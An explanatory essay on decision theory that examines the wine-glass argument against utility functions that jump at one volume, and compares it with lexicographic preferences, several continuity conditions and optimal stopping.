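# Discontinuous utility in continuous quantities and the wine-glass argument against it

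## The wine-glass argument and where it comes from

The wine-glass argument is a short argument in decision theory that preferences are irrational if they change abruptly at one exact value of a smoothly varying quantity, such as the volume of wine in a glass. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes.

A waiter pours wine into a glass, and the drinker can tell him to stop at any moment. As long as the glass is not yet full, she prefers more wine to less. But she likes an exactly full glass much less, because, suppose, she cannot lift it without spilling. At every moment before the wine reaches the brim, she would prefer a little more, so she keeps quiet, the waiter keeps pouring, and she ends up with the full glass she did not want. She and anyone else who knew her preferences could have predicted this, and the argument is that this counts against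 those preferences.

The wine-glass argument comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. It is a single sentence at the end of an answer in a thread that began on 29 June 2021 with a question about a different kind of preference. The argument can be stated exactly once a few terms are defined.

### Utility, lotteries and jumps

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay on the subject, gives the example of an agent for whom an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum one half. These numbers have no meaning apart from the choices they describe, so multiplying them all by 9.2 would not change what the agent chooses.

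An agent often cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its *expected utility* is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone offers to trade the agent's apple for a fair coin toss that gives an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the offer is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for the apple, so the agent should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes expected utility theory as the orthodox account of how to choose under uncertainty. The theory is essentially the rule that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility.

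None of this requires utility to vary smoothly. A *jump* is a point at which utility changes by a fixed amount however small the change in quantity. Jumps are not especially unusual. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, which discusses the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell's work, describes a step function in which utility jumps when the quantity of a good reaches a cutoff. A traveller who needs the exact fare for the last bus values coins in roughly this way, since they are no use to her until the final one completes the fare and gets her home. Fennell calls this "lumpiness in demand", and uses "lumpiness in supply" for goods that do not come in fractions, such as dogs. The question of continuity hardly arises for dogs, because there is no quantity between one dog and two, whereas the waiter can pour any amount of wine, and the only abrupt change in the story is in the drinker's preference.

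The simplest utility function that fits the story is the following. Let x be the fraction of the glass that contains wine, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Then

u(x) = x for every x below 1, and u(1) = 0.

We can call this the *model glass*. Half a glass has utility 0.5, nine tenths of a glass 0.9, and 999 thousandths 0.999, but a full glass has utility 0, the same as an empty one. Utility jumps at x = 1, so from a level arbitrarily close to the brim, the last bit of wine lowers the drinker's utility by almost a whole unit. The size of the drop doesn't matter, because if u(1) were 0.9, the full glass would still be worse than every level between 0.9 and 1, and the story would be the same.

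### The question about lexicographic preferences

The LessWrong thread was about *lexicographic preferences*. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share their first. An agent with lexicographic preferences has a list of values, (u₁, u₂, …), and compares two options on u₁, using u₂ only if they tie exactly on u₁. For lotteries, the agent calculates the expected value of each entry separately, then compares the resulting lists in the same way. A parent has preferences of this form if she would not accept the slightest risk to her child for any amount of money, but would pick the better paid of two equally safe jobs.

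The questioner had read *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and wanted to know whether arguments of its kind exclude such an agent. The essay takes a rule of expected utility theory and shows someone who breaks it losing something for no return. In its first example, someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then trades the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. She now has the slice she started with and is a penny poorer. A series of trades like this is called a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson even claims that arguments of this kind can defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

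Another of the essay's examples is closer to the wine glass, because the agent has to act more than once. In a well-known experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and the person gets nothing if it lands the wrong way. The essay imagines a switch initially set to the $1 million option. Before the toss, a person with both preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million option. If the coin lands the right way, she faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back. She would have done better to leave the switch alone, so the essay calls what she does a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

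The essay has further demonstrations about consistent rates of exchange between goods and the rules of probability. It has none for continuity, and a lexicographic agent gets past the ones it does have. Suppose Alice begins with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then gives up one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. That leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than making no trades. Now suppose that Alice cares about oranges first and uses apples only to break ties. She makes the first trade and refuses the other two, since each would lose her an orange. She finishes with 3 oranges and no apples, which she prefers to what she started with, and no series of trades like these will leave her worse off by her own preferences.

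Her preferences do break one well-known rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few axioms, including a form of continuity (the word has several meanings in this literature). For any three outcomes, a best, a middle and a worst, the axiom requires some probability p at which a chance p of the best, and otherwise the worst, is exactly as good as the middle one for sure. The questioner's counterexample uses outcomes that the agent values at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A chance p of the best, and otherwise the worst, has the value (p, 0). If p is even slightly above zero, this beats (0, 1) on the first entry, and the second entry is not compared. If p is exactly zero, it loses. So no value of p makes the two options equal, and her preference reverses as soon as p rises above zero. As in the wine-glass case, there is an abrupt change in response to a smooth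 quantity, though here the quantity is a probability rather than a volume of wine.

Assuming continuity as an axiom does not show that anyone does worse without it. The February 2023 forum post *there are no coherence theorems* makes a similar complaint about several famous results. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms. It contains nothing about dominated strategies or exploitation, and the post makes the same point about Leonard Savage's related theorem. The post seems right on this point, so the question in the thread was fair, and citing the theorem would not have answered it. The questioner needed an example in which someone without continuity does visibly badly.

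Most of the replies did not offer one. One respondent argued that lexicographic preferences are compatible with this family of results if one drops certain assumptions of smoothness and boundedness, because they are a limiting case of ordinary utility. Suppose each outcome has the single utility u₁/a + u₂/a² + …, where a is a large number, so that each entry in the list counts for a times less than the one before. An outcome worth (0, 1) then has utility 1/a², and a chance p of (1, 0) has expected utility p/a. The two are equal at p = 1/a. As a grows, this balancing probability shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the preferences become lexicographic. Another respondent suggested admitting probabilities that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, so that a balancing p still exists. Others objected that in a noisy world two options almost never tie exactly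 on the first value, so the later ones would hardly ever decide anything and an agent might as well not compute them.

### The stopping game

Only one answerer tried to show that a lexicographic agent would defeat itself. In the game described, the player may say "stop" at any time t between 0 and 1, and then receives a lottery that gives an outcome the player values at (0, 0, …) with probability t and one valued at (1 + t, 0, …) with probability 1 − t. If the player never says "stop", then t = 1. The answerer claimed that the player will naturally wait until the end and receive (0, 0, …) for certain, although stopping at the start would have guaranteed (1, 0, …). The answerer also called it dubious to assume that someone can decide afresh at every instant, since this means making infinitely many decisions in a finite time.

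The game does not work, and the arithmetic is short. Only the first entry of the list is ever different from zero, so the value of stopping at time t is

t × 0 + (1 − t)(1 + t) = 1 − t².

This is 1 at the start and then falls. Waiting increases the prize but reduces the chance of winning it. Over a short interval dt, the larger prize adds (1 − t)dt to the expected value and the smaller chance subtracts (1 + t)dt, a net loss of 2t × dt. The two effects cancel at t = 0, which may be why waiting looks harmless, but at every later time the loss exceeds the gain. A player who understands the game says "stop" at once, which gives the highest expected value.

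Another commenter pointed this out, asking why anyone would wait when the expected payoff is 1 − t², and the answerer conceded the mistake. Someone also replied under the answer that they did not know whether the example had appeared elsewhere and were unsure how seriously to take it. This seems to be the answerer commenting on their own example, but the wording does not confirm this.

The game has other problems besides the arithmetic error. The second entry is zero in every outcome, so the tie-breaking that makes a preference lexicographic is never used, and an ordinary agent with a single utility function would play in exactly the same way. The expected value, 1 − t², also falls to 0 without a jump. Whether some other game could succeed where this one failed is a separate question about continuity in probabilities.

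In the next sentence of the same answer, the answerer added that one could "similarly" argue that it is irrational for utility to be discontinuous in the amount of wine in one's glass, because someone with such a utility will let the waiter fill the glass and feel disappointed the instant it is full. Despite the word "similarly", the problems with the game argument do not refute this one, as a comparison of the two at the same points shows.

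| t, or fraction of the glass filled | Value of stopping in the game | Value of stopping in the model glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answerer wanted a game in which waiting is attractive right up to the end and the end is bad. The model glass has that shape, but the game's payoffs do not. The glass also involves no lottery and no list of values, so the mistaken expectation and the idle second entry do not carry over to it. The game and the glass both assume a fresh decision at every instant, which is the assumption the answerer called dubious.

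### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the remark has five premises.

1. Before the glass is full, a little more wine is always better.
2. The drinker acts on this at every instant.
3. So the glass fills.
4. A full glass is worse than an almost full one.
5. A utility function that leads to foreseeable regret is irrational.

From these it follows that the drinker's utility function is irrational.

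The first and fourth premises describe what the drinker likes, and together they produce the jump. In the model glass, the first premise means that u(x) < u(y) whenever x < y < 1, and the fourth means that u(1) is lower than u(x) for every x close enough to 1. The model glass is a function constructed to satisfy both.

The second premise is that she chooses by comparing the wine she has with slightly more wine. At each level below the brim, she finds slightly more to be better and therefore says nothing. The original remark gives only the result, that she will let the waiter fill the glass, but that result requires something like this premise.

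The third premise is an intermediate conclusion that follows from the first two once we specify how the wine is poured. Suppose the level rises steadily, so that the fraction of the glass that is full at time t is t. By the second premise, she never says "stop" before t = 1, so the glass is full at t = 1.

The fifth premise is the only one about rationality, and without it the first four describe a disappointing outcome but don't show that anyone was irrational. *Predictable regret* means ending with an outcome that one could have foreseen would be worse than an available alternative. The drinker in the model glass meets this description. She knows her own preferences and what the waiter will do if nobody stops him. She ends with utility 0, but would have had 0.5 if she had stopped him at the halfway mark. She has followed what *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls a dominated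 strategy. Like the woman with the pizza, she is no better off than when she began, but nobody has taken any money from her. There is no trade and no opponent, and the waiter gains nothing, so the criticism rests entirely on the outcome being worse, by her own standards, than one she could have had.

The remark's own conclusion is broader than this one because it rules out any utility function that is discontinuous in the amount of wine, whereas the first and fourth premises describe a utility that rises towards a point and then drops there. In the example of the traveller's fare, utility is also discontinuous, but it jumps upwards. She is delighted when the last coin arrives, so a story that ends in disappointment does not obviously apply to her.

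## Four things continuity can mean

The conclusion of the wine-glass remark is that utility must be continuous in the amount of wine. The strength of this claim depends on what "continuous" means, and writers on choice use the word for several conditions. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, write that "there is no standard continuity assumption", since different theorems have needed different ones. The drinker in the model glass violates two of the four conditions below and satisfies the other two, including the axiom that the questioner on LessWrong asked about.

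### Continuity in the ranking of amounts

Suppose first that the drinker chooses only between sure amounts of wine, so all we need is her ranking of them. The ranking is continuous if, whenever she strictly prefers x to y, she also strictly prefers every amount close enough to x over every amount close enough to y. Equivalently, if a sequence of amounts converges to some amount, and every amount in the sequence is at least as good as y, then the limit is too. The same must hold for "at most as good as y".

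Gérard Debreu connected this condition to utility functions in a 1954 theorem. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya, 2023) states the theorem for a general class of spaces, including any unbroken range of amounts. On such a range, a complete and transitive ranking is continuous if and only if some continuous utility function represents it.

The word "some" matters, because a continuous ranking has discontinuous utility functions as well. Let the amount of wine run from 0 to 2 glasses, and let

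v(x) = x for x below 1, and v(x) = x + 5 for x from 1 upwards.

This function jumps by 5 at a full glass, but it ranks sure amounts exactly as the function x does, with more always better. The waiter's pouring involves no chance, so a drinker with utility v would behave just like a drinker with utility x. Such a story cannot show that the jump in v is irrational without also showing that preferring more wine to less is irrational.

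The jump matters when there is risk. Suppose each drinker can choose between 0.9 of a glass for certain and a fair coin toss between 0.5 and 1.1 glasses. The drinker with utility x values the toss at 0.8, so she takes the 0.9. The drinker with utility v values the toss at (0.5 + 6.1)/2 = 3.3 and the sure amount at 0.9, so she takes the toss. Closing the gap in v would not change her ranking of sure amounts, but it would change which gambles she accepts.

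In the model glass, the jump appears even without risk. The drinker prefers 0.9 of a glass, 0.99, 0.999 and so on to half a glass. These amounts converge to a full glass, which she likes less than half a glass, so her ranking is not continuous. Relabelling the utilities cannot remove the jump. A continuous function with the same ranking would give 0.99, 0.999 and every later amount a higher value than 0.9. Its value for a full glass would then be at least as high as for 0.9, and so higher than for half a glass, which contradicts the ranking.

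The drinker violates only the "at least as good" half of the definition, called upper semicontinuity. The traveller who needs the exact bus fare violates the other half. Sums short of the fare are all as useless to her as no money, but they converge to the fare, which she prefers. If she had even a slight use for small change, she would always prefer more money to less, and her ranking would be continuous even if her utility still jumped at the fare.

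Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, reports a later theorem of Debreu's, from 1964, that any ranking with a utility function also has a continuous one. The theorem applies to the drinker's ranking, but it doesn't contradict the previous point, because continuity here is relative to a notion of closeness that comes from the ranking itself. In that sense, a full glass is close to an almost empty one, because she likes them about equally, and far from a glass that is 999 thousandths full. The model glass is continuous in this sense. But the waiter varies the wine by volume, not by position in her ranking, so volume is the relevant measure of closeness.

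Lexicographic agents also violate continuity in the ordinary sense. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık 2022) gives an example that fits Alice, who cares about oranges first and apples second. She compares a third of an orange and no apples with a bundle that contains one apple and a growing piece of orange. She prefers the first bundle while the piece is smaller than a third. Once it reaches a third, the apple breaks the tie and she prefers the second, so her preference reverses without passing through indifference.

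Her case is in one way more extreme than the drinker's, because no utility function, even a discontinuous one, represents her ranking. In a simple example from Knoblauch, the first value can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the second is either 0 or 1. For every first value t, the agent prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so a utility function would have to leave an interval between the utilities of those two options. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more numbers t than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

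### Archimedean continuity

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom keeps the outcomes fixed and varies their probabilities. Gustafsson states it with strict preferences. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to getting B for certain. There is also some probability q in the same range at which she prefers B to the gamble with q in place of p. So C is never so bad that the slightest risk of it outweighs the gain from B to A, and A is never so good that the slightest chance of it makes up for the risk of C. Given the other axioms of expected utility theory, this is equivalent to the version in which some probability makes her indifferent between the gamble and B.

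The model glass satisfies it. The drinker prefers 0.9 of a glass to 0.5, and 0.5 to a full glass. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of 0.9 of a glass and a 0.4 chance of a full glass has expected utility 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54, so she prefers it to half a glass, which has utility 0.5. If the chance of getting 0.9 of a glass is only 0.5, the gamble's expected utility is 0.45 and she prefers the half glass. She is indifferent between the two when that chance is 5/9.

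For any three outcomes with utilities a > b > c, the balancing probability is (b − c)/(a − c), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. A jump in utility somewhere between the three amounts makes no difference, because the amounts stay fixed while the probability changes.

As Hosoya points out, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires no notion of closeness between outcomes. The outcomes could be cities or careers as easily as volumes of wine, so the theorem alone implies nothing about continuity in a quantity. The drinker is an expected-utility maximiser who satisfies every axiom of the standard theory.

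The wine-glass argument is therefore of limited use in the discussion it came from, because the questioner's agent violates Archimedean continuity and the drinker does not. If the argument succeeds, it supports a requirement that goes beyond expected utility theory rather than one of the theory's axioms.

In Gustafsson's own example of a violation, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. The drinker, by contrast, will risk a full glass if the odds are good enough.

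The word "Archimedean" has a second use that can cause confusion here. Ghosh and colleagues define the condition for any options that can be averaged, including bundles of goods. Averaging 0.9 of a glass with a full glass gives 0.95 of a glass, whereas a lottery between them gives one or the other. If the condition is about averaged amounts, the drinker violates it, since she prefers half a glass to a full one but prefers any average of a full glass and 0.9 of a glass to half a glass. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a theorem that this condition is equivalent to continuity of the ranking for suitable ranges of goods where more is never worse. This may partly explain why one word has been used for so many conditions.

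### Continuity over lotteries

A stronger condition lets amounts and probabilities vary together. Two lotteries count as close if you can turn one into the other by moving a small part of the probability any distance along the scale of amounts and the rest only a short distance. A guaranteed 0.99 of a glass is then close to a guaranteed full glass, because all the probability moves by only 0.01 of a glass. A 99% chance of a full glass and a 1% chance of an empty one is also close to it, because only 1% of the probability moves far.

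Mathematicians call this notion of closeness the *weak topology*. A sequence of lotteries converges to a lottery P if the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the amount converges along the sequence to that function's expected value under P. Preferences are continuous in this sense if they carry over to the limit. That is, whenever one sequence of lotteries converges to P, another converges to Q, and the agent finds each lottery in the first at least as good as its counterpart in the second, she also finds P at least as good as Q.

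Jean-Michel Grandmont proved in 1972 that this condition, together with independence, forces utility itself to be continuous in the quantity. Independence is the axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. In Hosoya's version, preferences that satisfy independence are continuous over lotteries if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of a bounded, continuous utility function. Relabelling cannot remove a jump here, because a utility function for lotteries is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

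The model glass fails the test. The sure amounts 1 − 1/n are 0, 0.5, 0.667, 0.75, .... They approach a full glass and their utilities approach 1, but the utility of a full glass is 0. So the drinker prefers every amount from the third onwards to half a glass, but she does not prefer their limit, a full glass, to half a glass.

The function v fails as well, although its ranking of sure amounts is continuous. The coin toss between 0.5 and 1.1 is worth 3.3, which is more than any sure amount below a full glass but less than a full glass, which is worth 6. So the toss is better than every amount in the sequence and worse than the amount they converge to. Hosoya's proof applies the same method to any jump in utility. Some lottery has an expected utility inside the gap, and the preference between that lottery and the sure amounts reverses at the limit. Continuity over lotteries therefore excludes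 every jump, upwards or downwards, as the conclusion of the wine-glass remark requires.

It also rules out unbounded utility. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0, a bicycle is worth 1, and for every n there is a prize worth more than 2ⁿ. A 1-in-2ⁿ chance of that prize is worth more than 1, so the agent prefers it to the bicycle, however large n is. But as n grows, these lotteries converge to getting nothing for certain, which is worse than the bicycle, so the agent's preferences are not continuous. Hosoya considers this condition too strong, since economists routinely use the square root and the logarithm of wealth as utility functions, and neither is bounded. His replacement requires continuity only on each of a series of growing ranges that together cover every amount, and it holds exactly when utility is continuous, bounded or not. The two conditions are equivalent for wine in a glass,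 because every continuous function on the range from empty to full is bounded.

### A margin for every preference

Gustafsson uses another condition in his money-pump arguments. Consider again the woman with circular preferences over pizza. If she would not give up even a fraction of a penny for the slice she prefers, she could trade in circles all day and lose nothing. Gustafsson excludes this with *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*. If an agent prefers X to Y, then there is some *souring* of X that she still prefers to Y. A souring of X is just like X except that it is certainly worse in one dimension she cares about, such as how much money she has. The idea is that anyone with a strict preference has it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny amount to satisfy it. (*Unidimensional Continuity* in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) is a different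 condition, closer to the Archimedean axiom.)

When the amounts of wine are certain, the model glass satisfies Gustafsson's condition. The drinker prefers half a glass to a full one, and she still does if someone takes a sip from the half glass. Any amount she prefers to another lies between empty and full, where utility varies smoothly, so a small enough reduction preserves her preference. A full glass is not a counterexample because there is no amount she likes less.

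Gustafsson also has a parallel condition, which requires the agent to still prefer X to some slightly improved version of Y. The drop at the brim makes this condition harder to meet. The natural way to improve a full glass is to take out a sip, but that immediately makes it better than half a glass. A nearly empty glass would have the right intermediate value, but it is hard to describe as a full glass with one thing changed. If the agent also cares about money, this difficulty disappears, because a full glass and a penny is slightly better than a full glass and still worse than half a glass.

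The traveller violates the original condition if she cares only about catching the bus. She prefers having the fare to having no money, but if she loses any part of the fare she is no better off than with nothing. No souring of the fare is therefore worse than the full fare but better than no money. A second dimension can provide such a souring. If she also dislikes rain, having the fare and standing in the rain for a minute is worse than having the fare in the dry, but better than being stranded.

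The traveller's problem is that her utility jumps from one level to another and no available option has a value in between. The function v has a larger jump but does not have this problem. Someone with that utility function prefers a full glass to 0.9 of a glass, and also prefers 0.95 of a glass to 0.9.

Alice satisfies the condition too, provided that she can divide her fruit. If she prefers a bundle because it has more oranges, she will still prefer it with a little less apple, or a little less orange if it contains no apple. If the oranges are equal and she prefers three apples to two, she also prefers two and a half to two. This is useful to Gustafsson because he uses the condition as a premise in his argument against lexicographic preferences, and the premise does not by itself rule them out.

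### Rationality or mathematical convenience

Theorists have long disagreed about whether rationality requires continuity or whether continuity is just an assumption that makes the mathematics work. Uyanik and Khan object to treating it as a technicality. They cite a 1941 theorem by the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg, which shows that if someone choosing from an unbroken range of options has continuous preferences and always strictly prefers one of any two different options, her preferences must be transitive. David Schmeidler later proved that continuous and transitive preferences over such a range must be complete. So anyone who thinks a rational person can find two options incomparable has reason to be careful about granting continuity as a formality.

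These theorems show that continuity has consequences for behaviour, but an assumption can have consequences and still be one that rational people sometimes violate.

The other view is prominent in measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons such as "longer" or "better". Its counterpart to continuity is *solvability*. In its restricted form, solvability requires that if one level of a good makes a bundle better than a target and another level makes it worse, some level makes the bundle exactly as good as the target. Ghosh and colleagues explain that *Foundations of Measurement*, a standard treatise from 1971, classifies this as a *structural* axiom, meaning that it restricts the cases under study more than the numerical representation requires. Solvability can fail because the options are too sparse, even when nothing is wrong with anyone's preferences. For example,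 if the target is worth the square root of 2 and the good comes only in amounts that can be written as fractions of whole numbers, no amount matches the target exactly.

Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker, whom Ghosh and colleagues quote, hold that solvability is the main empirical content of continuity and that it is better to assume it directly. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, had already argued for the solvability approach over the continuity approach. Spinu and Wakker (2012) derive expected utility for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes without continuity constraints, so expected utility theory can do without continuity over lotteries even as a mathematical tool. Solvability is also a substantive assumption. R. Duncan Luce and Louis Narens once thought that weakening it was "largely a technical matter" but later found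 that many important results fail without it.

The structural view does not quite justify the drinker's discontinuity, because every amount of wine from empty to full is available and the jump is in her preferences. But she satisfies restricted solvability. Suppose her utility is u(x) plus an amount for money. Since u takes every value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, she can always match a target that lies between two levels of wine. With v, by contrast, no amount of wine alone can match a target worth 3. If Köbberling and Wakker are right about the empirical content of continuity, the drinker's preferences satisfy all of it. Any finite list of her choices would also fit a continuous utility function that falls very steeply just before the brim.

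The dispute over the Archimedean axiom is more openly about rationality. Gustafsson defends the axiom as a rational requirement. MacIver, in *On the Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem, Part 1*, calls continuity "simply false", because he prefers a kitten to a sandwich but would not exchange the sandwich for a kitten and a real chance of destroying the world. A commenter, Paul Crowley, replied that little changes without the axiom, since the result is a lexicographic theory in which the first value settles most decisions. MacIver answered that dropping the axiom changes a great deal, because practically every model that uses utility theory relies on a single real number for each option. Losing that number would be a serious inconvenience, but this does not show that refusing the trade is a bad choice.

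The drinker violates two of these conditions, but Debreu's and Grandmont's theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not show that anyone who violates their conditions will do worse. Saying that her preferences are discontinuous over lotteries only restates that her utility jumps, so the wine-glass argument has to show why she should mind the jump.

The table compares her with a lexicographic agent like Alice.

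| Condition | Model glass | Lexicographic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranking of sure amounts | Violates | Violates |
| Archimedean continuity | Satisfies | Violates |
| Continuity over lotteries | Violates | Violates |
| Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, for sure amounts | Satisfies | Satisfies if the goods are divisible |

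## Which jumps leave no best place to stop

No amount of wine in the model glass is best. Utility approaches 1 as the wine nears the brim, but it never reaches 1 because a full glass has utility 0. If the drinker stops the waiter before the brim, she could have done better by stopping him slightly later.

Small changes to the story remove this problem but keep the jump. Suppose the drinker can lift a full glass without difficulty and minds only if wine spills onto the tablecloth. Let x now be the amount poured, as a fraction of what the glass holds, so that it can exceed 1. Her utility is x up to and including 1, and 0 for anything more. It still drops by a whole unit, but pouring exactly 1 is best. The earlier function v also has a best stopping place if the waiter pours at most one full glass. Utility then jumps from almost 1 to 6 at the brim, so it is best to stop there.

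Some upward jumps, however, also leave no best place to stop. Suppose the restaurant gives a free dessert, worth 1 to the drinker, to anyone who takes more than a full glass, while every drop past the brim spoils the tablecloth. Her utility is x up to 1 and 3 − x beyond it. Pouring 1.01 gives her 1.99 and pouring 1.001 gives her 1.999, but pouring exactly 1 gives her only 1. The less she spills the better, provided she spills something, and there is no smallest spill, so no amount is best. She is in less danger than the drinker in the model glass, because once the wine is past the brim she has no reason to let the waiter go on, and she can expect to end a little below 2.

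### Upper semicontinuity

What matters in these cases is how utility at the jump compares with utility on either side of it.

| Glass | Just before the jump | At the jump | Just after | Best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model glass | 1 | 0 | (no more wine) | None |
| Bad only if it overflows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Function v, up to a full glass | 1 | 6 | (no more wine) | 1 |
| Dessert for more than a full glass | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |

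In the second and third rows, utility at the jump is at least as high as the values it approaches from either side, but in the first and fourth it is lower than one of them. A function is *upper semicontinuous* at a point c if, for every ε > 0, all amounts close enough to c have utility below u(c) + ε. It follows that if a sequence of amounts converges to c and their utilities converge to some number, that number is at most u(c). Continuous functions are upper semicontinuous everywhere, and so are functions whose only jumps are like those in the second and third rows.

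An upper semicontinuous function always has a maximum on a closed and bounded range, meaning one that includes its endpoints and is finite in length. The proof starts with a sequence of amounts whose utilities rise towards M, the least upper bound of all the utilities (or grow without limit, if there is no bound). Some subsequence of these amounts converges because the range is bounded, and its limit c is in the range because the range is closed. By upper semicontinuity, u(c) is at least as high as the limit of the utilities, so M is finite and u(c) = M. For continuous functions, this is half of the extreme value theorem, which also guarantees a minimum.

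The proof breaks down for the model glass at the last step, because the amounts converge to a full glass and u(1) is 0.

The wine-glass argument therefore supports at most upper semicontinuity. In any closed and bounded range, the traveller who needs the exact fare has a best amount of money to hold, and the drinker who minds only overflow has a best amount of wine to pour.

### Bad jumps that do no harm

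A drinker's utility need not even be upper semicontinuous for her to have a best stopping point. Suppose she enjoys wine up to 0.8 of a glass and then slowly tires of it, so that her utility from drinking x of a glass is x up to 0.8 and 1.6 − x from there to just below the brim. A full glass still has utility 0. Her utility falls towards 0.6 and then drops to 0, so it is not upper semicontinuous at 1, but she does best to stop at 0.8, before the drop. Another drinker might value every amount below a full glass at 1 and a full glass at 0, in which case any amount less than a full glass is best.

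A defender of upper semicontinuity could reply that these drinkers have a best stopping point only because of what the restaurant happens to offer. Suppose the host pays the first drinker at a rate worth 2 units of utility per glass, and that this adds to her utility from the wine. From 0.8 upwards, her total utility is now 1.6 + x, which rises towards 2.6 as she nears the brim. At the brim it is only 2, so she no longer has a best stopping point.

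The reply works for any bounded utility function that is not upper semicontinuous at some amount c. Let L be the highest value that utility approaches near c, which is above u(c). The host can charge a fee that changes continuously with the amount, is zero at c, and elsewhere is just large enough to keep her total below L. Such a fee exists because any excess of utility over L shrinks to zero as the amount approaches c. Her total can then come as close to L as she likes without reaching it. If the utility function is upper semicontinuous, no continuous scheme of fees and payments can do this, because the total is still upper semicontinuous and has a maximum. So a bounded utility function guarantees a best stopping point under every such scheme exactly when it is upper semicontinuous.

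That is a good reason to want upper semicontinuity if rationality requires there to be a best option whatever the host offers. But even continuity doesn't guarantee a best option in every set. Suppose a drinker has the continuous utility function u(x) = x and the restaurant forbids full glasses. She can have any amount from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and every amount is worse than some larger one. Nobody would call her preferences irrational because of this. The drinker in the model glass faces the same choice once she rules out the full glass, since both drinkers rank the remaining amounts identically. A missing best option is therefore weak evidence of irrational preferences. The wine-glass argument also depends on the drinker in the model glass ending up with the full glass.

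Ranges without an upper limit cause the same difficulty. If the waiter has an endless supply and the drinker always wants more, she has no best amount, even if her utility is smooth.

### The size of the loss

A drinker in the model glass who stops the waiter at 1 − ε gets utility 1 − ε. This is ε below the upper bound, and she can make ε as small as she likes but never zero. If the glass holds 150 millilitres, stopping one millilitre short of the brim leaves her less than 0.007 below the bound, and stopping one drop short, at about a twentieth of a millilitre, leaves her about 0.0003 below it. If an almost full glass is worth £6 to her, stopping one drop short costs her a fifth of a penny, while letting the glass fill costs her the whole £6.

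No available amount has utility 1. If she stops at utility 1 − ε, some other available amount is better, but none is better by as much as ε. So wherever she stops, she could have foreseen that another available outcome would be better. If the fifth premise of the wine-glass argument rules out predictable regret of any size, it rules out every choice in the model glass, including stopping a drop short. A version that rules out only large regrets would leave her many acceptable stopping points, but it would not determine which to choose.

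She can keep her loss small because her utility has an upper bound. Suppose instead that her utility is 1/(1 − x) below the brim and 0 at the brim. Half a glass is then worth 2, 0.9 of a glass 10, and 0.99 of a glass 100. From any stopping point, she could double her utility by letting the waiter fill half the remaining space, so no amount is even close to best.

### When the reward is uncertain

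The mathematical theory of *optimal stopping* deals with the same problem when chance affects the reward, such as when an investor decides when to exercise an option or a researcher decides when to end a clinical trial. A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. It is optimal if no other stopping time has a higher expected reward.

If there are finitely many chances to stop, an optimal stopping time exists under a mild condition. Cox (2019), in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a set of lecture notes based on the standard textbook by Goran Peskir and Albert Shiryaev, assumes that the largest absolute value of the reward has a finite expected value. The proof works backwards, assigning a number to each chance. The last chance is assigned its reward, because the player has to take it. Each earlier chance is assigned the larger of the reward for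 stopping then and the expected value of the next chance's number. The resulting sequence, called the *Snell envelope*, is the smallest process that never lies below the reward and never rises on average. It is optimal to stop when the reward first equals the envelope.

If the waiter fills the model glass in ten equal pours, the Snell envelope is 0.9 until the tenth pour and 0 after it. The reward first equals the envelope after the ninth pour, so stopping then is optimal.

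With infinitely many chances, there may be no optimal stopping time. By Cox's second theorem, under the same kind of condition on the largest reward, one exists if and only if the reward is certain to equal the Snell envelope after finitely many steps. The first time they are equal is then an optimal stopping time. For example, if the waiter fills half the remaining space with each pour, the glass is ½ full, then ¾, then ⅞. If the reward is the fraction of the glass that is full, the envelope is always 1 but the reward is always less than 1, so no optimal stopping time exists.

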